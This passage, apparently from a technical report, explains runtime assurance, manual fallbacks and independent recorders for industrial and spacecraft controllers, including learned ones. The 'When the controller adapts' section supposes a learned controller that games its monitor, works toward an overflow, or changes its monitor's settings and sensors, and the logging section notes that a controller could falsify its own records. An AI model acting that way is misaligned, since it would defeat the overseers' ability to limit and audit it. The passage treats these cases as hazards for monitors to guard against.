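| The valve takes three minutes to stop the flow, not two | 10.5 metres |
| The level sensor reads 0.3 metres too low | 10.3 metres |
| The level sensor sticks at 8 metres | No limit, because the monitor never switches |

Any of these faults can occur even if the monitor's software is correct. A crew could cause the first by fitting a larger pump without telling whoever calculated the threshold, and rust could cause the second.

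Engineers can allow for errors of known size. If the pumps might add 0.6 metres a minute, the valve might take two and a half minutes, and the sensor might read 0.2 metres low, the monitor should switch at

10 − 0.6 × (2.5 + 1/6) − 0.2 = 8.2 metres

The extra caution reduces usable storage by about 0.7 metres. A fixed margin cannot cover the stuck sensor, because its error keeps growing. To detect that fault, the monitor needs an independent channel, such as a float switch at 8.2 metres or the balance of inflow and outflow.

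### Runtime assurance in flight

Aerospace engineers use the broader term runtime assurance for a system that checks an unverified controller's commands during operation and overrides or changes the unsafe ones. The unverified controller can be a person. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A ground-collision avoidance system, first installed on F-16s in 2014, predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

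That system switched completely to a backup manoeuvre. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), which describes an Air Force Research Laboratory programme, contrasts switching with filters that choose the safe command closest to the controller's own. At the tank, a filter might reduce the pumps from full power to 40% rather than shut the valve. Filters interfere less with the job, but Jäger and colleagues note that some may turn a restriction on and off rapidly near a limit, which wears out equipment. Many must also solve an optimisation problem within each control cycle.

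Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoided the optimisation by blending two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 while the aircraft is far inside its recovery region and reaches 1 at the edge. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. Flight tests of this method in September 2024 used a modified F-16, with a human pilot who deliberately pushed against the limits. In one test, the system kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to leave that band in both directions.

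The researchers count all 14 test points as successes. In the test that limited the load on the pilot to 4 g, however, the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded slightly late. Their simplified model did not allow for this overshoot. A valve that closes more slowly than expected could cause the same kind of error.

### Tests on learned controllers in 2025 and 2026

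Few learned controllers have flown in space. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a review, describes one mission that tested the supporting software in orbit but never ran the AI algorithm there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) reports ground tests of a learned controller on flight-like hardware. It attributes much of the field's scepticism to the lack of any guarantee that such controllers are stable in all conditions.

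On May 27, 2025, in an experiment named APIARY, a US Naval Research Laboratory team let a learned controller fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres across that uses fans to move around inside the International Space Station. The controller had been trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, in simulation, where it earned points for approaching the target position and lost them for moving fast (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025). NASA's usual controller was the baseline.

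The robot attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes, and one, a docking, failed. When its position error passed a set threshold, the software automatically switched to NASA's controller, which held the robot still. An operator then ordered another attempt, and the robot docked even though the ground had lost its signal.

The switch worked. The team could not determine why the docking had failed, but suspected an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. NASA's controller relies on the same estimate, so a larger error might have caused both controllers to fail. The test showed that a takeover can work, but it did not show that the learned controller was worth the risk, since that controller was less accurate than the baseline in the undocking data.

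Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, tested a neural network on a small satellite. The network had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with attitude-control hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in calculating the pointing commands and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between them.

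In orbit, the satellite never pointed too close to the Sun. It stopped meeting the pointing requirement after about 1,250 seconds because it had to turn away as the Sun approached the target. A separate statistical model, which the team calls a watchdog, predicted performance from activity inside the neural network. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the requirement. This result is promising, but a single event does not show how often the watchdog would miss a problem or raise a false alarm. The team left its results on the safety guardrails, which can override the network, for a later paper.

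The most detailed test of switching used a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. Jäger and colleagues built a Simplex system for the robot and first ran 4,000 simulations in which the steering command went the wrong way for three seconds. The monitor looked one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path. In these simulations, the robot followed exactly the equations that the researchers had used to compute the recovery region.

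On the real robot, the same one-step check failed badly. Its equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. The researchers introduced steering faults on circular tracks and tried longer look-ahead times. The table adds up their results for all three tracks and three sets of baseline controllers.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Baseline takeovers | Takeovers in which the robot broke the limit | Largest distance from the path |
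|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 metres |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 metres |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 metres |

The monitor took an average of 0.028 milliseconds per decision over 81,749 decisions, and 4.13 milliseconds at most, out of the 50 available in each control cycle.

The researchers then used a neural network trained to imitate a person driving the robot. In three runs with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds and no artificial faults, the baseline took over three times, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The researchers chose 0.6 seconds because 0.5 had sometimes failed. They found this margin by trial, so the mathematical proof no longer covers the real robot by itself. A different surface or a heavier parcel might need a different margin.

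### Google's data-centre cooling

An early industrial example used several of the same safeguards. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to save energy when cooling Google's data centres. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and asked for an automatic version. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the AI was directly controlling the cooling in multiple data centres.

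Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded low-confidence actions, then chose the one that would use the least energy within the operators' safety limits. The data centre's local control system checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

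Google also confined the AI to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings for safety. If the AI broke a safety limit, the controls moved automatically and gradually to a neutral state. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the ordinary on-site rules then took over. The on-site rules were important because the AI ran in the cloud. A site that cut its outside links would lose the AI but could keep its cooling.

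Cooling efficiency had improved by 12% when direct control began and by around 30% nine months later. Google measured the energy used per unit of cooling against the period before AI control, so the data centres' total electricity use fell by much less. Gamble and Gao describe the system as safe and dependable but do not report how often its safeguards acted. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the fallback had been shown to work or had hardly ever been needed.

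### AI in industrial plants today

Industrial plants still use machine learning mostly for analysis and advice. On December 3, 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It lists uses such as spotting early signs of equipment trouble, predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions to operators. Some modern industrial controllers also run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. Companies typically use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on the business side, sometimes with data exported from the plant.

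The list mixes established uses with possible ones, so it does not show how many plants let AI issue commands. The agencies expect the number to grow because equipment makers are building AI into their devices. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work, which conflicts with the isolation plans described earlier. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product can work offline and to insist on being able to turn off its AI features.

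Where AI affects control, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend setting thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's performance falls too low or its outputs become unsafe. The agencies let each operator choose the values. A waterworks might return to its ordinary level controls if the AI's forecast of demand is more than 20% wrong for an hour, or if a command arrives more than 30 seconds late. The larger tank would still need its monitor, because its pumps can raise the water from 6 metres to 8.92 in under six minutes, and a trigger that takes an hour could act too late to prevent an overflow.

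Operators should also work out in advance how to bypass or replace the AI, and add those steps to their safety and incident procedures. Every AI-enabled process needs a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. This is easier if the old controls remain installed and connected. If a company removes them once the AI is working well, operators following the written procedure will have nothing to switch to.

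The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, so human approval alone is a weak safeguard. At the larger tank, a person who took three minutes to review a command would be too slow to keep up with the water. Human approval suits decisions such as next week's pumping schedule, but fast processes need an automatic limit.

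The agencies' guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. Their main reason is that these models can produce plausible but false information. The agencies also note that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question may get different answers.

A more accurate model would weaken this objection, but its reliability would still be hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that any safety function fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure. They might have to repeat all of those tests after updating the model. For a decision as simple as closing a valve at a certain level, a relay is much easier to verify.

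### When the controller adapts

The earlier calculations for backups multiplied failure probabilities, which is valid only if the controller and its backup fail independently. Independence is harder to assume for learned systems. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating learned components leaves them vulnerable to correlated faults and shared design faults. A watchdog trained on the same simulations as the controller could have the same blind spots. A controller that keeps learning might even drift towards conditions in which the monitor is least accurate, for example if it saves more energy when the level sensor reads low.

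In Simplex, the monitor works even if the controller's faults are not random. The threshold at the tank is set on the assumption that the controller always runs the pumps at full power, so it prevents an overflow even if the controller is deliberately trying to cause one. Hobbs and colleagues write more generally in the 2021 tutorial that a verified runtime assurance system protects the plant whatever the primary controller does.

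This reply is strong as long as the controller can affect the plant only in ways the model includes. If it can also open a second inlet, recalibrate the level sensor or change the monitor's settings, the calculation no longer covers the worst case. Engineers therefore have to trace everything the controller can reach, just as they trace cables to check an air gap. Hardwiring the monitor to its own sensor and valve removes many of these paths.

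A related worry is that the controller will not keep behaving as it did in testing. A learned controller's network is usually fixed once training ends and gives the same output for the same input, but its performance can still decline if the plant changes, which the agencies call model drift. Updates can also change its behaviour. Hobbs and colleagues expect spacecraft to move from fixed networks to periodic updates from the ground, and perhaps later to learning on board. They acknowledge that on-board learning would limit testing beforehand and leave safety heavily dependent on watchdogs and guardrails.

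Under runtime assurance, a new version of the advanced controller does not change the proof for the monitor and baseline, but it can change how often they have to act. Suppose the baseline fails on 1 takeover in 1,000. With one takeover a year, the tank should overflow about once in a thousand years. If the controller drifts until the baseline has to take over every day, the tank should overflow about once in three years. Operators should therefore track the number of takeovers and treat a rise as a fault in the controller, even if every takeover succeeds.

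Operators may also not know why a learned controller acted. The agencies recommend logging its inputs and outputs and, where possible, using models that people can interpret. But they consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial plants. The monitor's decisions are much easier to explain. An operator can see that the valve closed because the level passed 8.92 metres, even without knowing why the controller was still pumping.

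That explains the takeover, but it doesn't show whether it is safe to hand control back. Astrobee's operator tried again without knowing why the first docking had failed, which was reasonable for a small robot that could hold its position. At a chemical plant, engineers might need days to examine the controller, and they would have to rule out tampering as well as a training fault. A baseline that only shuts the tank's inlet valve will eventually leave users without water, so the site also needs a simple controller that can keep the pumps running, or people who can run them by hand.

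## Running the plant or spacecraft by hand

If operators trust neither the controller nor its automatic backup, they have to run the equipment themselves or shut it down. A manual fallback prepares them to do so. For a small pump, the fallback may be a switch, a measuring stick and a page of instructions. A large plant may need several shifts of people to read gauges and turn valves for weeks.

### What a manual fallback consists of

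Staff need to know beforehand what should make them take over. At the example tank, the trigger could be a mismatch of more than 4.5 cubic metres between the flow meters and the change in level, or a bell that rings when the water passes 4.5 metres. Someone on every shift needs the authority to act on the trigger without calling a manager. Taking over can interrupt deliveries, and an operator who expects blame for a false alarm will be tempted to wait for another reading.

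According to the NRC's 2007 guidance on manual actions during fires at nuclear plants, written procedures help operators recognise what has happened, direct them to the right action, and reduce confusion when instruments give conflicting signals. The procedure should also explain where and how to do the task, and with which tools, unless any trained worker would know how to do it. As with the isolation plan, staff need a printed copy.

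Manual controls have to bypass whatever has failed. One example in the NRC's guidance on shared digital defects is to connect them downstream of any equipment the defect could affect. A hand-operated circuit breaker in the pump's power cable can stop the pump even if a defect disables the stop button on the tank's touchscreen. According to the fire guidance, even a handwheel can fail, because damaged wiring can make a motor tighten the valve so hard that nobody can turn it.

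Operators also need readings that do not depend on the controller, so that they can choose an action, guide the person carrying it out, and confirm that it worked. If one person reads the gauge and another stands at the valve, they need radios or telephones that will keep working during the emergency. An internet telephone may share a network with the controller, and breathing masks muffle speech. Keys, torches, ladders and special tools should be in a fixed place that everyone knows.

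Manual operation can also require far more people than a plant normally employs. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or at least five to cover holidays and sickness. If one person works at the tank while another keeps the log in the control room, the site needs at least ten. All of them need training, and they will lose the skill if they never practise.

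### One takeover in order

Suppose the tank's screen has shown a water level of three metres for the past 48 minutes, although the pump is running, so the operator lowers a measuring stick into the water. The stick shows 3.8 metres, so the screen is wrong and the water will reach the rim in 72 minutes.

The operator tells the shift supervisor, who declares manual operation over the radio and writes down the time. From then on, one person gives the orders and nobody sends commands from the screen. This prevents two people from working against each other, for example by restarting a pump that a colleague has just stopped.

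Next, someone opens the pump's circuit breaker. At 3.8 metres, the tank holds enough water for about 15 hours, so the crew does not need to rush the remaining steps. They turn a selector switch beside the pump from "automatic" to "local", which disconnects the controller's output wire, and lock it in place. Otherwise, the controller could restart the pump as soon as somebody closed the breaker. They leave the controller switched on if it is safe, since its memory may help investigators find out what went wrong.

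The crew can now follow the controller's old routine by hand. They start the pump when the water falls to two metres and stop it two hours later, when the water reaches four metres. The level then takes eight hours to fall back to two. While the pump is running, the person at the tank measures the depth every 15 minutes, and each reading should be 25 centimetres higher than the last. The person in the control room writes down each reading and works out what the next should be, so they can quickly spot a measuring mistake or a change in demand. When the pump is off, one reading an hour is enough.

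The float switch stays in service throughout, so it can still cut the power if the worker at the tank forgets the pump or falls asleep while it is running. At the end of a shift, the outgoing crew hands over a written note with the tank level, the state of the pump and the time of the next action. After one full ten-hour cycle in which the readings match the predictions, the supervisor can reasonably call the operation stable.

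Before returning to automatic control, staff must find and repair the fault. If they suspect tampering, they also reload the controller's program from a clean copy. They then let the controller run for a cycle or two with its output still disconnected and compare its commands with the crew's actions. The best time to reconnect it is when the pump is off and the water is near three metres, far from both limits. Before reconnecting it, staff check that its settings and its record of the pump's state are correct, because otherwise it might start the pump the moment they turn the switch. Someone stays by the breaker for the first automatic cycle. A larger plant would hand back one control loop at a time.

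### Time available and time required

This crew had over an hour to prevent an overflow. Where people may have only minutes, US nuclear regulators want evidence that they can act fast enough. The NRC (2016) set out the method in chapter 18 of the *Standard Review Plan*, which its staff use to examine applications. The applicant works out the time available by analysing how the plant would respond to the event. It then estimates the time required by adding up how long the operators would take to do everything needed, including recognising the alarm, choosing a procedure, talking to each other and walking to the equipment. The applicant may count only on alarms, displays and controls that would still work during the event, and only on the smallest crew the plant's licence allows, unless it can show that more people would arrive in time.

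At the tank, suppose the relay that should stop the pump has welded shut, so neither the controller nor the float switch can cut the power. When the water passes four and a half metres, the float rings a bell in a building eight minutes' walk from the pump. The water is rising by a metre an hour, so it will reach the rim in 30 minutes. The operator takes 4 minutes to notice the bell, 6 to diagnose the problem, 8 to reach the pump, and 5 to open the breaker and check that the water has stopped rising. The time left over is

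30 − (4 + 6 + 8 + 5) = 7 minutes

That margin depends on a correct diagnosis. Suppose the operator blames the controller's program instead of the relay and walks to the cabinet to switch off the controller. The welded relay will keep the pump running. The cabinet is eight minutes' walk from the building and another eight from the pump. The table assumes that a second diagnosis takes as long as the first, and that switching off the controller and checking the result takes five minutes.

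| When the operator discovers the mistake | Total time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 23 minutes | 7 minutes to spare |
| Before leaving the building | 29 minutes | 1 minute to spare |
| On reaching the cabinet | 37 minutes | 7 minutes too late |
| After switching off the controller, when the water keeps rising | 42 minutes | 12 minutes too late |

In the last case, about eight cubic metres of water spill over the rim. One method the NRC accepts is to set the margin equal to the longest time needed to recover from any single credible mistake. Here that recovery takes 19 minutes, so the operator needs 42 minutes in all but has only 30.

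The waterworks could gain time by ringing the bell earlier. A separate float at 4.2 metres would give 48 minutes' warning, enough to recover from the mistake with 6 minutes left. But the pump normally stops at four metres, so a float only 20 centimetres higher may set off the bell when the water is just choppy. Moving the controller next to the pump would remove the second walk and save 8 minutes, but that would not be enough by itself.

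Analysts can also estimate how often a crew will be too slow. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a method that uses the whole time window, the delay before the first sign of trouble, the time needed for the physical work and the median response time. At the tank, the delay is 4 minutes and the walk and physical work take 13, which leaves 13 of the 30 minutes for diagnosis. If diagnosis times follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve with a long tail of slow responses, the chance of running out of time is

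1 − Φ[ln(*W*/*m*)/σ]

where *W* is the time left for diagnosis, *m* is the median time that crews need, σ measures how much they vary, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With *W* = 13, *m* = 6 and σ = 0.5, the operator is too slow about 1 time in 16. If the crews are more alike and σ is 0.3, the figure falls to about 1 in 200. Ringing the bell at 4.2 metres raises *W* to 31 minutes and reduces the chance to about 1 in 2,000, even with the larger σ. All three figures leave out wrong diagnoses, so the real risk is higher.

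### Tests with real crews

Estimates like these are the first stage of the NRC's method. People who judge how long a task takes may be biased, especially if they want the answer to fit, so a separate group checks the estimate, for example by walking through the steps or using a partial simulator. If the margin is under 30 minutes or the situation is complex, this group should use at least two methods, and the NRC reviews the action more closely. An action needs evaluation no matter how much time is available.

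The next stage tests all the plant's operating crews in real time on a full simulator. Crews must do any work outside the control room on the actual equipment or an accurate copy, with allowance for conditions such as travel, poor lighting and locked doors. They pass only if their average time is no longer than the original estimate and each crew's time plus the margin is shorter than the time available.

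Suppose five crews at the tank take 19, 21, 22, 24 and 27 minutes. Their average of 22.6 minutes is just within the estimate of 23. With the bell at 4.2 metres, the slowest crew also passes, since 27 minutes plus the 19-minute margin is 46, and 48 are available. Even the fastest crew would fail if the bell were at 4.5 metres. If a plant can't find a manual method that passes, the NRC advises it to consider automating the action.

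After approval, the plant must monitor whether its crews can still perform the action, but it does not have to repeat the full test periodically. Changes to equipment, procedures or training can make crews slower. The NRC also notes that an industry standard's time intervals for operator actions came from tests with analog controls and may not be accurate for digital ones.

Critics have objected to relying on manual actions even when plants test them. In 2005 NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, opposed a proposed rule that would have let plants use such actions in place of some physical fire protection. NIRS noted that an earlier draft had drawn more than 400 public comments, most of them opposed. The NRC withdrew the proposal in 2006. An NRC document on comments about its 2007 guidance records the opposite complaint, that theoretical requirements made the guidance very difficult to apply. The document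 also describes manual actions as typically less reliable than passive features such as fire barriers.

This ranking is sensible where a fire barrier can do the job, because a barrier works without having to detect or diagnose anything. People are more useful when a problem arises that no designer foresaw. The NRC's method can show that a crew can carry out a known procedure in time, but it cannot test the crew on a fault that nobody has imagined.

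### Crews at the controls of spacecraft

Spacecraft crews can have even less time than plant operators. During Artemis II, NASA's flight around the Moon in April 2026, a warning of a suspected cabin leak came 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. A warning five minutes later would have left only 10 minutes for a diagnosis, and the pilot, Victor Glover, later said that such a delay could have changed everything (Dobrijevic, 2026, *Cabin leak suspected*).

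In 1997, commander Vasili Tsibliyev attempted two manual dockings at the Russian space station Mir, and only one succeeded. In February, he and two crewmates arrived in a Soyuz spacecraft that was docking automatically. Within metres of the station, the crew noticed a slight misalignment, and Tsibliyev docked by hand, according to Spacefacts' *Resident Crews of the Mir*.

On June 25, Tsibliyev was aboard Mir, steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards the station by remote control, using hand controllers and television pictures from the ship. Progress ships normally docked with an automatic system made in Ukraine, but Russia could no longer afford it, according to NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*. Mission control had told the crew to test an existing manual system, TORU, as a replacement. Tsibliyev had no reliable measurement of the ship's distance or speed, and the station was hard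 to pick out against the clouds below. The Progress came in too fast, missed the docking port and hit a solar array and the Spektr module, which began to leak air.

The crew also saved the station by hand. Flight engineer Alexander Lazutkin, helped by American astronaut Michael Foale, cut the cables running through Spektr's open hatch so they could seal it. Disconnecting the module's solar panels left Mir with about half its power, according to SpaceNews. NASA (1997) reported that the collision came shortly before a communications pass, so the crew had to start responding without help from the ground.

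Tsibliyev was considered one of the best TORU operators, so his skill alone cannot explain the difference between the February and June dockings. In February, he was inside the spacecraft he was steering, two days after launch, and had only a small error to correct over the last few metres. By June, he had not practised on the TORU simulator for four months, because Mir did not have one. A test in March had also failed when the television picture cut out and a Progress passed about 200 metres from the station. Two dockings are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. But the June test removed the automatic system's distance measurements without giving the commander a good substitute, and skill with the hand controllers could not fully make up for that.

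Artemis II took a more cautious approach to manual flying. On April 1, a few hours after launch, the crew practised near the rocket stage that had just released their Orion capsule. Orion turned around automatically and stopped about 300 feet away. The crew first made tiny movements to check that the capsule responded properly, then approached to about 30 feet, following NASA's published preflight plan. They then backed away and approached a second target on the stage's side. The exercise took about 70 minutes and ended with an automated departure burn, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update*.

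The docking demo was the first time anyone had flown Orion by hand. In Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026), Glover describes the response as quick and precise, although the capsule was very slow to roll. He also found the ride quieter than in training. Engineers cannot fully learn how the capsule handles from a simulator on the ground.

Three days later, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen flew Orion for 41 minutes in deep space and tried two thruster modes, as NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4* reports. Controllers cancelled a third session, planned for April 8. According to Starlust's *Artemis II mission update*, they needed the time for a propulsion test, and manual flying would have disturbed the steady conditions the test required.

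The two sessions lasted 111 minutes in total, less than 1% of the flight. Both were planned tests with working equipment, and the first relied on Orion's own navigation sensors. They are good evidence that a crew can steer the capsule, but little evidence of whether a crew could take over from a failed computer or cope with false readings. NASA also leaves major engine burns to the automatic system. A burn needs precise timing and direction, so a person is more useful for deciding whether it should go ahead than for steering through it.

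### Restoring power in Ukraine

In December 2015, attackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors took over the companies' control systems and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. This cut power to more than 225,000 people, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019). Some operators watched the cursor move on their screens and could not stop it.

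The attackers also tried to prevent a quick recovery. They damaged the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, erased control-room computers, and flooded at least one company's telephone lines with calls. Even after the companies regained their networks, they could not close many breakers remotely, so they switched to manual mode and sent crews to the substations to close them by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later.

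The manual fallback succeeded because it depended on very little of the damaged system. The breakers still worked, each had local controls, and the crews knew how to use them and could drive to the sites. Running the grid without central control took more work than restoring the power, because staff had to stay at substations or travel between them and report readings that the computers would normally have collected.

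The Senate committee wrote that the attack could have been worse if Ukraine had relied on manual technology as little as most American utilities did. This is plausible, but a single case can't show how long the same attack would have cut off power elsewhere. The attackers also left the breakers and transformers largely undamaged. If they had destroyed large transformers, staff with handles and radios could have done little until replacements arrived.

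### Aluminium by hand at Norsk Hydro

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, had to run many plants manually after a ransomware attack on March 19, 2019. The malware encrypted files on thousands of computers. The company disconnected its plants from each other and from the central network, refused to pay the ransom, and restored its systems from backups.

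After the attack, the smelters, which make raw aluminium in electrically heated pots, kept running close to normal with more manual work. The factories that press aluminium into window frames, car parts and other shapes were disrupted more, because they depended on computers for customers' orders and machine settings. Some workers followed old paper instructions, and retired employees came back to help. A week later, most of the pressing division had recovered to 70–80% of normal production, but its building-systems unit was almost at a standstill.

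Norsk Hydro first estimated that the attack cost 300–350 million Norwegian kroner, or about $40 million, in the first week. Its estimate for the first half of the year was 550–650 million kroner. The manual fallback kept the company's furnaces safe and let it fill many of its orders. But it could not replace everything the computers did, since workers still had to find out what a customer had ordered before they could set a press by hand.

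The attack on Norsk Hydro disabled ordinary computers much more than the machines' own controls, so the company's experience is better evidence about working without office systems than about working without industrial controllers. A plant that lost its controllers as well would have a harder time.

### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

The Ukrainian attack prompted a proposal in the US Senate to study older technology as a way to protect the grid. Senators Angus King, Jim Risch and others introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in June 2016 and again in January 2017 and January 2019. The 2019 version would set up a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories, working with energy companies that volunteered. A separate working group would evaluate the technology and write a national engineering strategy. The bill authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million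 for the working group and reports.

The grid cybersecurity bill's sponsors argued that people and simple devices could block an attack that software could not. An intruder would "have to actually physically touch the equipment", they said in a statement quoted in Power Magazine's *Senators Renew Push for Return to Analog in Grid Cybersecurity Bill*. Idaho National Laboratory was studying one such device, which it called a disrupter. It would sit between the network and a vital machine and use the machine's physics to limit what a remote command could do. At the tank, a simple equivalent would be a mechanical timer that cuts the pump's power after three hours, whatever the controller commands.

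Robert M. Lee, the head of the security company Dragos, had helped the US government investigate the Ukrainian attack. He supported limiting the software in sensitive equipment to what a business needs. He thought analog systems could work well against attacks that try to destroy machines, such as the Aurora test of 2007, in which researchers wrecked a generator by opening and closing its breakers at the wrong moments. But he warned that they would not replace ordinary cybersecurity. In Ukraine, the attackers used the grid's own controls to open breakers. Opening a breaker is a normal operation, so a device that blocks dangerous commands cannot easily stop an attacker from doing it.

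Rob Manning of EPRI was more sceptical. He said the grid had become far more complex since the days of analog control, and that inserting analog devices would have unintended consequences and could compromise newer functions such as bringing in renewable power and adjusting customers' demand. The Energy Department supported the bill's goals. It also told senators in March 2017 that many energy companies already carried out similar assessments to meet mandatory standards or as part of their own checks.

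Manning's objection is strong against rebuilding the whole grid with analog controls, but the bill only proposed a study of the most critical systems. A wind farm's output may change too quickly for a person to balance by telephone, but a crew can still close a breaker at a hospital's substation. The cost of the study was also small compared with that of a long blackout. Lee's point is harder to answer because it concerns a limit on what even a well-designed analog device can do.

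The Senate passed an earlier version in December 2018, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. The next Congress included the measure in the annual defence act, which the president signed on December 20, 2019. The law required the working group to evaluate analog and other non-digital controls, purpose-built control systems and physical controls. The Energy Department set up a task force and, in June 2022, published a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering".

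Under this approach, engineers consider early in a design how an attacker could misuse a system, and limit the possible damage by physical means where they can. It covers training, the design of digital systems, and planning to operate without digital controls. The strategy is voluntary, and the 2019 bill gave federal agencies no new power to regulate. The main result has been guidance and a design method, which do not require utilities to install analog backups. The law also did not create a test of how long utilities could run by hand.

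### How long plants could run by hand

The 2026 survey by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, provides some evidence on that question. It is the organisation's ninth annual survey of industrial control system security (SANS, 2026). *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* reports that 696 practitioners took part (Zorz, 2026). Only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34% said they could partly do this, and 40% did not know.

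The survey also asked industrial security chiefs what they expected to happen if attackers fully compromised the office systems. Of those who answered, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected to manage temporarily by hand. None expected to reduce or halt operations. SANS cautions that this sample was smaller than the main survey's.

The two groups answered different questions. A plant that loses its office systems may still have a working controller, but the practitioners were asked about losing central control for more than two days. The chiefs who expected to work by hand "temporarily" may also have meant a few hours. The answers therefore do not prove the chiefs wrong. The 40% who did not know are more worrying, because someone who has done a two-day manual exercise would probably know the answer. Even 48 hours is far short of the weeks to months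 that CISA's CI Fortify programme recommends planning for.

Some of the people who would do the manual work do not take part in the planning. Leaders said that office security staff had to attend 83% of their tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary attack, while plant managers and front-line engineers and operators had to attend only 58%. Such exercises can settle who has the authority to disconnect a controller, but someone has to try operating the equipment to discover a seized valve or a missing key.

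Many plants also depend on a few experienced people. In the survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. A site may therefore lose a workable manual fallback when one person retires. Written procedures and practice for every shift reduce this risk, but only if the veterans help write the procedures and someone else then tries to follow them.

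Among organisations that tested their resilience plans at least once a year and had fully included industrial systems in their recovery planning, 46% said they could restart their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are the organisations' own predictions, and well-funded companies may be better at both testing and recovery. A timed trial at the plant would be better evidence.

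## Keeping records the controller cannot alter

After taking over by hand, the tank's crew left the controller on so that investigators could read its memory. But the controller wrote that memory itself. If its level sensor stuck at three metres, the log shows three metres all afternoon and seems to confirm the reading on the screen. An intruder who changed the controller's program could probably change its log too.

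Sokolov (2026) writes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that in any self-report "the witness is also the suspect". He compares a self-reported log to an aircraft crew's own logbook. A flight recorder is stronger evidence because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. A digital signature doesn't make a log equally strong evidence, because it proves only which key signed the entries, and an intruder may have replaced the software that holds the key.

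### What makes a record independent

A recorder at the tank should have its own level sensor. It can also have a current clamp around the pump's power cable, which shows whether the motor is running, regardless of what the controller commanded. Investigators will also want the controller's readings and commands, to learn what it was reacting to. These can reach the recorder through a data diode, which passes data in only one direction, so nobody can use the recorder as a route to the pump. The controller can still send harmful data through the diode, so the recorder should store whatever arrives and never treat it as an instruction.

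The recorder also needs its own clock. Suppose an operator opens the pump's breaker at 2:10 p.m., but the controller's clock is four minutes slow and its log shows the pump stopping at 2:06. An investigator comparing that log with the operator's notes could conclude that the controller stopped the pump by itself.

A separate battery keeps the recorder running through a power failure. The recorder's storage should accept new entries without letting anyone change old ones. Write-once discs physically prevent changes, while ordinary disks rely on software permissions that an administrator can lift. Another copy, kept off the network and preferably in a different building, protects against fire as well as tampering.

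### Paper, flight recorders and plant databases

| Record | What it captures | How long it lasts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper log | Readings and actions that staff write down | As long as someone stores the paper | Staff copy numbers from the controller's screen or fill in a missed round from memory |
| Chart recorder (a pen on moving paper) | A continuous line for a few measurements | Weeks per roll, then as long as someone stores it | The pen dries out or the paper jams |
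| Flight recorders | Cockpit sound, and data such as speed, altitude and heading | Hours, before new material replaces the old | They lose power or record over the evidence |
| Plant database copied through a one-way link | Up to thousands of readings and commands | Months or years, depending on the disks | It stores false readings, or loses data when the link is overloaded |

Paper records are slow and coarse, but malware cannot edit them. On a chart that moves two centimetres an hour, a 30-metre roll lasts about two months and one millimetre covers three minutes. The chart can show that a tank overflowed on Tuesday afternoon, but not whether a pump or a valve failed first. A written log can include things that no sensor measures, such as a smell of burning or who gave an order.

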